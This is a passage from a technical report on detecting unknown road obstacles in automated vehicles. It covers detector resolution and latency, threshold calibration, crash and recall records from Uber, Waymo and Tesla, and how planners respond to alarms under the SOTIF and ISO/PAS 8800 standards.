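The box would appear as wide as a DINOv2 patch only once the car was 48 metres away. If the car detected the box at that distance, it would still hit it at about 107 km/h if it had been travelling at 130 km/h, or at 61 km/h if it had been travelling at 100 km/h. To stop in time, the car would have to be travelling at no more than about 82 km/h.

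Laskar and colleagues found that small objects are also harder to detect. On ISSU's static images, UNO's component F1 was 28.5% for the smallest group (roughly 7 by 7 to 16 by 16 pixels), 51.1% for the next larger group and 77.8% for the one after that. The box at 69 metres would belong to the smallest group. At 111 metres it would be too small to count, because ISSU ignores anything below 7 by 7 pixels.

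Other tests also leave out the distances that matter on a motorway. RoadObstacle21's size filter would delete a detection of the box at 111 metres, and Nekrasov and colleagues scored LiDAR detections only within 50 metres. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a car at 130 km/h could stop for a small box.

A longer lens would help. The focal length would have to be about 5,200 pixels for the box to span 14 pixels at 111 metres. With an image 2,048 pixels wide, that would narrow the horizontal field of view from 49 to 22 degrees, so the car would need another camera for junctions and bends.

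### Running time

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 130 km/h travels 278 metres in that time, two and a half times its stopping distance. Computing the outlines with SAM 3 takes 75% of the processing time. Without them, SAFe would still need about 1.9 seconds, in which the car would travel 70 metres, and its detections would be less accurate on most of the datasets where *SAFe* compares the two versions.

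The faster version of PixOOD processes an image in 13.3 milliseconds, or about 75 a second, on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The car travels about half a metre in those 13.3 milliseconds. De Martino and colleagues had aimed for 25 images a second. The original program processed about four a second on the same computer, even with a small encoder and scaled-down images.

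The last step took most of that time. It ran on the main processor and handled one class after another. De Martino and colleagues therefore calculated the scores in advance for a 200-by-200 grid of values of PixOOD's two numbers per class, the logit and the distance. The graphics processor now looks up the nearest four grid points and interpolates between them. Moving this step to the graphics processor cut the time per image from 235 to 62 milliseconds with almost no change in AUPRC. Lower numerical precision and Nvidia's TensorRT software, which optimises a network for a particular chip, accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

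De Martino and colleagues measured the AUPRC of 87.5% on LostAndFound with full-size images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, but they measured the speed of 75 images a second with images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side. A full-size LostAndFound image contains 10,658 complete DINOv2 patches, while a reduced one contains 990, so the Jetson would probably process fewer than ten full-size images a second.

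After the reduction, the 30 cm box would be about 3 pixels wide at 69 metres and 2 pixels wide at 111 metres. It would fill the width of a patch only at about 15 metres, a distance within which a car could stop from about 41 km/h.

De Martino and colleagues don't report accuracy on LostAndFound at the lower resolution, but they did test that resolution on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with obstacles added by computer.

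| Longer side of image | DINOv2 AUPRC | DINOv2 FPR95 | DINOv3 AUPRC | DINOv3 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 43.6% | 30.1% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| 896 pixels | 46.8% | 31.6% | 24.9% | 45.6% |
| 640 pixels | 39.5% | 37.4% | 10.6% | 56.4% |

DINOv2's AUPRC falls by four points from the largest images to the smallest, while DINOv3's falls by 46. DINOv3 is more accurate on large images, but this drop makes it the worse choice at the speed a car needs. The drop on roads could differ, because it depends on how large the obstacles are in the images.

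The timing also excludes loading and preparing the image, and the Jetson ran in its highest power mode. In a car, the detector may have to share its computer with the software that recognises traffic, predicts movements and plans a path. Shoeb and colleagues suggest using lower numerical precision, training smaller networks to imitate larger ones, and designing detectors to work alongside networks that perform several tasks at once.

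### Choosing a threshold

A car's detection threshold must be set before the car meets an obstacle, but AUPRC and FPR95 don't measure how well a method performs at a threshold fixed in advance. Shoeb and colleagues warn that these metrics can therefore hide the fact that some methods have only a narrow range of useful thresholds, so a small change can greatly affect what they detect.

Suppose in the test images, road pixels score up to 0.90 and obstacle pixels at least 0.92. A threshold of 0.91 separates them, so the AUPRC is 100%. Now suppose a different camera raises every score by 0.02. The order of the pixels stays the same, so the AUPRC is still 100%, but a threshold fixed at 0.91 now flags some ordinary road. If the camera lowered every score by 0.02 instead, the car could miss obstacles.

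Engineers could tune the threshold on images of known obstacles, but the result would be reliable only if future obstacles had similar scores. RoadObstacle21 contains 31 types of object. Even if these were a random sample of everything that ends up on roads, a detector that found all 31 could still miss up to 9% of all types, with 95% confidence. The true figure could be higher because researchers chose the objects instead of sampling them at random. More photographs of the same objects wouldn't solve this problem.

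A fairer test would set the threshold on some objects and measure recall on others, in different places. LostAndFound allows this because Pinggera and colleagues included nine objects in its original test set that are absent from the training set, and recorded the whole test set in different surroundings. This test would show how well a threshold carries over to those nine objects, but not how well it carries over to other obstacles.

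Engineers can instead set the threshold by the false alarm rate they will accept in ordinary driving, as with PixOOD's calibrated score, but even a low rate can produce many false alarms. In a LostAndFound image reduced to 640 pixels, the road covers about 150 patches. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about 1.5 false alarms per image, or almost 40 per second at 25 images per second.

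To average one error per hour, the detector could wrongly flag only about one road patch in 14 million. Estimating such a low error rate takes a lot of normal driving in all the conditions the car will meet. Errors also tend to persist from one image to the next, so there would be fewer separate incidents than wrongly flagged patches. A stricter threshold reduces these errors, but normal driving doesn't show how many more obstacles the detector would then miss.

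The benchmarks also contain far more obstacles than real roads do. At 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, a dataset of images with obstacles, about 88% of the pixels SAFe flags belong to an obstacle. SAFe also wrongly flags an average of 320 road pixels per image. If it did the same on real roads, and only one image in 10,000 contained an obstacle, it would flag about 3.2 million normal pixels for every 2,400 obstacle pixels, and its precision would fall to less than 0.1%. The real figure could be better if many of SAFe's errors occur along the edges of obstacles, because an empty road has no such edges.

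## What has happened when automated vehicles misread what was in front of them?

After a crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the vehicle's detector missed from recorded data, without the labels that show this in a benchmark image, and the public usually gets only a summary. An automated vehicle can fail to detect an object, mislabel it, or recognise it and then respond badly because prediction or planning went wrong.

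Investigation reports and recall filings contain examples of failures at each stage, although some do not identify the stage. No official finding in the cases below attributed the failure to an object outside the vehicle's list of classes.

### A pedestrian labelled as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other"

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained Uber's recordings, so its *Highway Accident Report* gives an unusually detailed account of what the software did.

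The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. From then on, the labels came from the LiDAR. The software labelled unknown objects "other".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
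| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. With only one position, it couldn't calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, the software used the goal to predict that she would move along the left lane, at right angles to the direction she was walking.

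Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. If the software had kept her positions from 3.9 seconds before impact onward, it would have recorded about two metres of sideways movement by the time it first labelled her a bicycle. The car was then about 50 metres away. ATG limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by 5 metres per second squared each second, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its limit. Even with these limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

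The label "other" caused a further problem because the software assigned unknown objects no goal and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to her right, but she was walking from left to right. Three tenths of a second later, the software changed the label back to "bicycle" and predicted a path in the car's lane, but the car could no longer steer around her.

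### One second without braking

The car still didn't brake hard, because the software suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking beyond ATG's limits. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, without warning the operator. According to the NTSB, ATG added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

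Immediate braking could have made the impact less severe. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. Braking at once within ATG's limits would have reduced the impact speed to about 56 km/h. ATG later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and with that setting the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. Both calculations assume that the brakes respond instantly.

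The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. She looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive driver could have stopped by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The NTSB also criticised ATG's oversight of its operators and its decision to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

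### Why a known class matters here

Uber's software had a class for pedestrians, so the crash wasn't a failure to recognize an unknown type of object. The NTSB found that the software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her correctly. The software had information that something was crossing the road, but lost much of it because its response depended on a stable label.

The same problem would arise with an unknown object. If it were labelled "other", the software would predict that it would stay put, which might be safe enough for a sofa lying still but not for a loose wheel rolling across the road. A better detector of unknown objects wouldn't have helped much in Tempe if its output had been passed on as "other", because the software reacted to that label only when the object was already in the vehicle's path.

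After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In ATG's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, ATG ran this test on the scene that had prompted the changes. It also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

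### Seven recalls by one company

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. A recall covers every vehicle with the affected software, so the vehicle counts below are fleet sizes, not numbers of cars that failed. Waymo owns these cars and fixes them mainly through software and map updates.

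| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Stage indicated by the stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | Prediction |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | Perception's damage score, together with the map |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions | Detection or response |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Prediction and planning |
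| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 flooded road entered | Response after detection |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Recognition, planning or both |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries | Recognition and avoidance |

The fleet grew tenfold over this period, so a higher count in a later recall doesn't necessarily mean that the software had become worse.

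### A pickup facing the wrong way

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the pickup was persistently out of line with the tow truck.

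Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the software failed to recognise the pickup as a vehicle. Like the overturned lorry, the pickup was a known object in an unusual position.

Waymo described the situation as exceptionally rare, which is plausible, since both collisions involved the same badly towed pickup truck. But the collisions also show how a fleet can repeat an error that a second human driver might have avoided, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

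### A pole with a low damage score

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to The Robot Report, the car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and the poles stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for the car to hit the pole. The pole stood within the road boundaries, with no hard edge mapped between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave it a low "damage score". It was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

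Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing. Judging by its name, it probably estimates how harmful a collision with the object would be, which a car needs to know to drive over a plastic bag but avoid a rock. If so, the car had detected the pole but misjudged the danger of hitting it. It is unclear whether the car had labelled the pole correctly, though poles are one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and a robotaxi company would almost certainly train its software on them.

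*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an automated vehicle safety blog, asks how such a score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, so the fault appeared only when the car pulled over towards a pole. A damage score is harder to set for unknown objects. An engineer can give all poles a high score, but a sofa that doesn't belong to a known class needs a score based on something else, such as its size and shape.

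Waymo updated the software and the map. The map update helps with permanent objects such as poles, but not with cargo that has just fallen onto the road.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), after 22 incidents involving Waymo vehicles, 17 of them crashes. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and apparent violations of traffic rules. The collisions with gates and chains come closest to the problem of undetected obstacles. None of the 22 incidents caused an injury.

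NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions between Waymo vehicles and barriers. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its automated driving system (ADS) detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". The report's field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported".

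This wording could describe very different failures. A LiDAR can miss a thin chain between its beams, the software can discard the few points that land on it, or the planner can treat a detected chain as harmless. We also do not know whether Waymo's software had a class for chains or gates. Cityscapes has a class for fences but none for chains, so a model trained on Cityscapes might treat a chain as unknown, but that is little evidence of which classes Waymo used.

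Waymo writes that software released in November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The filing includes no collision rates from before or after the update. The last listed collision happened more than a month after the first cars received the new software, but the rollout took until 26 December, so the car involved may still have had the old version.

### Water that the car detected

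On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The recall was for this fault, which meant that Waymo's cars might slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping.

The failure therefore arose after detection, although the exact step is unclear. The software may have underestimated the depth, or may have had a rule to slow down when the depth was uncertain. Flood water is difficult for obstacle detection because it can make a road impassable without sticking up from it as a box would. A method that measures height above the road could classify the flooded surface as drivable.

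Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars out of places and weather in which faster roads were more likely to flood. This makes the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road but doesn't improve how they respond to one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

### Cones that close a lane

Traffic cones are easy to see, but a row of them can close an otherwise empty lane. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

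In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Planning was at fault if a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, but the error came before planning if the car didn't recognise the zone. The "and/or" makes it impossible to tell how many of the seven cars made each error. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 events.

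Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. But eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

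California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and had no final remedy as of 30 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

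Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also for 4,488 vehicles, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. This car, too, seems to have recognised the directions and then failed to keep acting on them, much as Uber's software lost the woman's earlier positions.

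An anomaly detector would do little to help a car recognize a closed lane, because the cones, signs and asphalt are all familiar and the car has to interpret their arrangement.

### When a fix doesn't last

Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the construction zones were the third problem, after flooded roads and school buses, for which Waymo tried a quick fix and then had further incidents. He also thinks Waymo should have investigated thoroughly after the first construction-zone event on 11 April, instead of waiting until five more cars had made the same mistake.

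The school-bus recall shows how an update can create a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars stopped correctly for a school bus, but the software then wrongly classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo installed a fix that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

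Waymo's record therefore gives some support to Koopman's criticism, at least for closed lanes and school buses. The filings don't show how many faults Waymo fixed successfully without a recall, so they can't show how often its quick fixes fail.

### Lorries across the road

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake but require the driver to supervise. The clearest official finding that such a system failed to identify an obstacle comes from a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's 2017 report found that the car's systems were not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and did not do so. Autopilot didn't slow the car, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency brake activated.

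In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, again killing the Tesla driver. The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

A lorry is a known class for practically every driving system, so these weren't unknown-object failures either. The system in Williston failed because it wasn't built to respond to a lorry from the side. A long trailer across the road can have open space beneath it, and the car's forward sensors have to distinguish it from overhead signs and bridges.

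When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. NHTSA's conclusion was more about drivers' attention than the system's perception, and the total doesn't separate debris from cars, lorries and barriers.

### Set against the miles driven

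Recalls list failures but not the trips that went well. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

This is strong evidence that the cars avoid many ordinary crashes, though it comes from the company. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle strange objects, because crashes involving such objects are a small part of the total. Suppose human drivers had 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them caused by debris. A fleet with 18 injury crashes over the same distance would have 82% fewer, even if debris caused five of them.

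The recalls also mostly concern events that an injury rate doesn't include. Nobody was injured in the 16 collisions with gates and chains, the collisions with the utility pole and the towed pickup, or the 24 entries into construction zones and closed lanes. When a car drives into a coned-off lane while the workers happen to be elsewhere, the event doesn't appear in crash statistics.

In *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris* (2016), Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that human drivers in the United States had an average of about 51,000 police-reported debris crashes a year from 2011 to 2014, with about 9,800 injuries and 125 deaths annually. That is about twice the earlier estimate of 25,000 crashes a year that Pinggera and colleagues cite.

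Americans drove roughly 3 trillion miles a year in that period, so there was one debris crash per 59 million miles and one death per 24 billion. At those rates, human drivers would have had four or five debris crashes in Waymo's 270 million miles, and almost certainly no deaths. A fleet with a crash rate 50% higher would have had about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even that comparison would make Waymo look better or worse than it is, depending on where its cars drove. Debris is a particular problem on fast roads, and most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets. Police crash records also omit the many cases in which a driver hits a piece of tyre and carries on.

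### What the public record leaves out

Most of these cases became public because a car hit something, broke a traffic rule or appeared in someone's video. When NHTSA opened its 2024 investigation, it had Waymo's mandatory reports for the collisions but relied on publicly available reports for other incidents, such as cars entering construction zones or driving towards oncoming traffic. If an automated car fails to detect a ladder on an empty road and passes a few centimetres from it, there may be no public record.

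Reports also aren't required when a car detects a sofa as an unknown object and stops, or when it brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it from behind. Without records of these events, outsiders can't calculate the recall or precision of a detector in use, the two quantities on which the benchmarks depend.

The recall filings also lack the information needed to identify an unknown-object failure. Investigators would need the vehicle's list of classes, the labels and scores it gave the object, and the plan it made in response, and Waymo's filings contain none of these in full. The separate field for the cause is blank or marked "not reported" in all six filings that cover the events from the towed pickup to the first construction zones. The NTSB could trace every change of label in Tempe only because Uber gave it the data from the car. With a similar record for the 16 gates and chains, investigators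 could tell whether the cars had missed them, mislabelled them, or detected them and driven on.

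## What should a vehicle do with an alarm, and what do safety rules ask of it?

An alarm from an anomaly detector means something unfamiliar may be ahead, but it doesn't show how heavy the object is, whether it can move or how much harm a collision would do. The planner still has to choose whether to slow down, stop, steer round it, drive over it or ask a remote operator.

### A bag, a tyre and a deer

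Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects an unknown object 80 metres ahead, which it will reach in 2.9 seconds. If the object is a plastic bag, the car can drive over it, and hard braking would only endanger the people behind. If it is a lorry tyre, the car has to avoid it. The tyre will probably stay where it is, so the car can change lanes if the next lane is free. A deer running at 5 metres per second could cover 14 metres, the width of four lanes, before the car arrives. Changing lanes might put the car in the deer's path, so braking in a straight line is usually safer.

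A detector could give all three objects the same score. A planner that has only this score must treat them all alike, so it will either brake hard for bags or hit tyres. To do better, it also needs the object's height, its movement over several frames or an estimate of the harm from hitting it, like the damage score in Waymo's utility-pole recall.

The choice between braking and steering also depends on speed. To move sideways by a distance y, a car can accelerate to one side for half the time T and to the other side for the rest:

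T = √(4y / a)

Moving over by two metres at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared takes 1.4 seconds at any forward speed, but braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The table excludes the reaction delay and uses a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance to brake to a stop | Distance to move over by 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 20 m |
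| 100 km/h | 55 m | 39 m |
| 130 km/h | 93 m | 51 m |

Above about 71 km/h, steering around an obstacle takes less distance than braking, but it is possible only if there is room. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) bases the choice of an ordinary swerve on the gap's width and the time to collision. For narrower gaps, it considers controlled drifting, which is harder to carry out.

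Sometimes the best choice is to drive over the hazard slowly. *Vehicle-Dynamics-Aware Motion Planning for Pothole-Hazard Mitigation* (2026) describes a planner that steers round a pothole at 76 km/h because a car is following closely. When a pothole spans the whole lane, the planner slows from 68 km/h only enough to keep the impact within a set limit, since harder braking would shrink the gap behind. This requires calculating the impact, which a planner can't do for an object classified only as "unknown".

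A vehicle can use other drivers' behaviour to help decide how to get past an obstacle. The planner in *SDS++* (2024) stops the vehicle in front of an obstacle when it finds no permitted way past. If it observes other vehicles swerving round the obstacle and continuing, it treats their route as more drivable and crosses a solid lane line to follow them.

A remote operator can also help, though rarely in time to prevent a collision. A British paper for a UN working group, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which the person takes over. If an operator needed five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 100 km/h would travel 139 metres in that time. The car therefore has to slow or stop by itself before the operator decides whether it may cross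 a solid line or drive over a flattened box.

### Studies that connect alarms to planning

Few studies examine how the vehicle responds to an alarm. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) says it is unclear how planners should use anomaly detection, and *SAFe* leaves the link to vehicle control for future work.

The most complete example concerns drones. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe AESOP, which splits the decision between a fast detector and a slow one. The fast detector turns a description of the scene into a vector e and compares it with vectors eᵢ from earlier, uneventful operation:

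s = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

If nothing similar is on record, the score is high and AESOP uses a large language model to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous. While the model runs, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach any of several safe places, such as an empty field, which usually means slowing down. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone continues.

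In 500 simulated scenarios, a planner that kept options open during the language model's delay got the drone to the safe place the model chose every time. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

But a run counts as a success here if it reaches the chosen place, even if the choice was wrong. In a separate text-based test, GPT-4 called for a safety measure in 89% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, whereas step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average in Sinha and colleagues' timings. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 100 km/h would travel 42 metres, while the drone in their example would travel about 4 metres at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second. Their driving experiment,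 in the CARLA simulator, tested the detector but not the full planner.

Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, deal with objects that may not exist at all. Their planner calculates one plan that ignores the object and another that reacts to it, and requires both to start with the same movement. It then weights the costs of the two plans by the probability p that the object exists, adjusted for the detector's error rates:

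J = (1 − p) · J_ignore + p · J_react

Suppose p is 20%, the best plan for ignoring the object is not to brake, and the best plan for reacting to it is to brake at 3 metres per second squared. If the penalty for deviating from either plan grows with the square of the difference, braking at 0.6 metres per second squared gives the lowest expected penalty. The car slows slightly and recalculates when the next measurement arrives.

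The planner must keep enough distance to stop before reaching the object, however low the probability that it is real. This protects the car if the object is real, but a false detection that appears within the stopping distance would still cause hard braking. Taş and Stiller describe the method but report no test results.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) used the nuPlan driving benchmark to compare two systems that pass on different amounts of uncertainty about an object's class. The one that included this uncertainty coped better with complex scenarios in which the car's actions affected what happened next. This supports passing on more than a single label, although uncertainty among known classes is an easier problem than an object that belongs to none of them.

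Newer systems often replace the separate modules with one model that turns images directly into a path. Such a model can recognise a hazard and still fail to act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested this with pairs of simulated scenes identical except for an obstacle. Adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed scenes raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven cleanly, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was there. The obstacle belonged to a known class, so better detection of unknown objects would not have fixed this fault.

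### Nine false alarms an hour

A camera recording 25 frames a second produces 90,000 frames an hour. A detector that raises a false alarm in one frame out of 10,000 would raise nine an hour, far too many if the car brakes hard each time.

A vehicle can reduce false alarms by waiting for three more frames to confirm an obstacle. This takes 0.12 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 metres. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability of four in a row would be 10⁻¹⁶, or about one false alarm in 13 million years of driving.

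Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, though. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The nine flagged frames per hour then belong to runs averaging ten frames, so there are 0.9 runs an hour. The probability that a run lasts at least four frames is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves 0.66 false alarms an hour. Waiting for four frames removes only about a quarter of the false alarms, and the car would still brake unnecessarily roughly every hour and a half.

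Waiting longer before responding to an alarm filters out more false alarms, but the car travels further in the meantime. According to Taş and Stiller, phantom objects typically disappear within half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres. Requiring repeated detections can also delay the response to real obstacles. If a detector finds a distant box in 80% of frames, independently each time, it finds it in four given frames in a row only 41% of the time. Requiring three detections out of four would raise this to 82% but let through more false alarms.

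Whether an uncertain alarm justifies braking depends on the harm it could prevent. If braking causes an expected harm B and hitting the object would cause a harm H, braking is worthwhile when

p · H > B

If hitting a tyre is 100 times as harmful as braking hard, the car should brake even when there is only a 1% chance that the tyre is real. Hitting a bag may be less harmful than braking hard, in which case hard braking would be wrong even if the bag were certainly there. Gentle braking is less harmful, so a car can begin to slow at a lower probability than an emergency stop would require. A lorry close behind makes braking more harmful and so raises the probability needed to justify it.

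Needless braking is also a concern for regulators. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time. The complaints were drivers' reports, not findings, so they show that drivers considered sudden braking at speed dangerous but not how often it causes a collision.

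Simulation gives a more direct indication of the risk. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a driving model run through 150 scenes with and without an emergency brake. Without the brake, the car was at fault in collisions in 35 scenes. With it, nine of these scenes ended with a full score, but in 11 another vehicle hit the car from behind. Another 65 scenes had earned a full score without the brake, and nine of them lost that score with it. Braking thus replaced some frontal collisions with rear-end ones, which may be less severe. The number of rear-end collisions could be too high if the simulated drivers behind didn't react as real ones would.

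### Hazards without a malfunction

A car that brakes for a shadow or fails to detect a sofa on the road may have no broken part and no programming error. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the system in foreseeable ways.

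The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A sofa on a dry road by day, which the car detects in time | A sofa at night, which tests show the car detects too late |
| Unknown | An untested situation that the car would handle | An untested situation in which the car would crash |

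Developers reduce known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with varied tests and road driving, and any they find become known. The remaining risk must then be low enough to accept.

"Unknown" here describes the developers' knowledge, not the network's list of classes. A sofa can be an unknown object for the network but part of a known scenario for the engineers, who may have tested the car with sofas. Conversely, the towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit was a known object in a situation the developers had apparently not anticipated.

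ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for a trained model, choose and check its data, test it, argue that it is safe enough and monitor it in use. For an obstacle detector, checking whether the training images include snow or night driving is therefore part of the safety work. The document describes a process and sets no minimum AUPRC or maximum rate of false alarms.

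### The rules in late 2026

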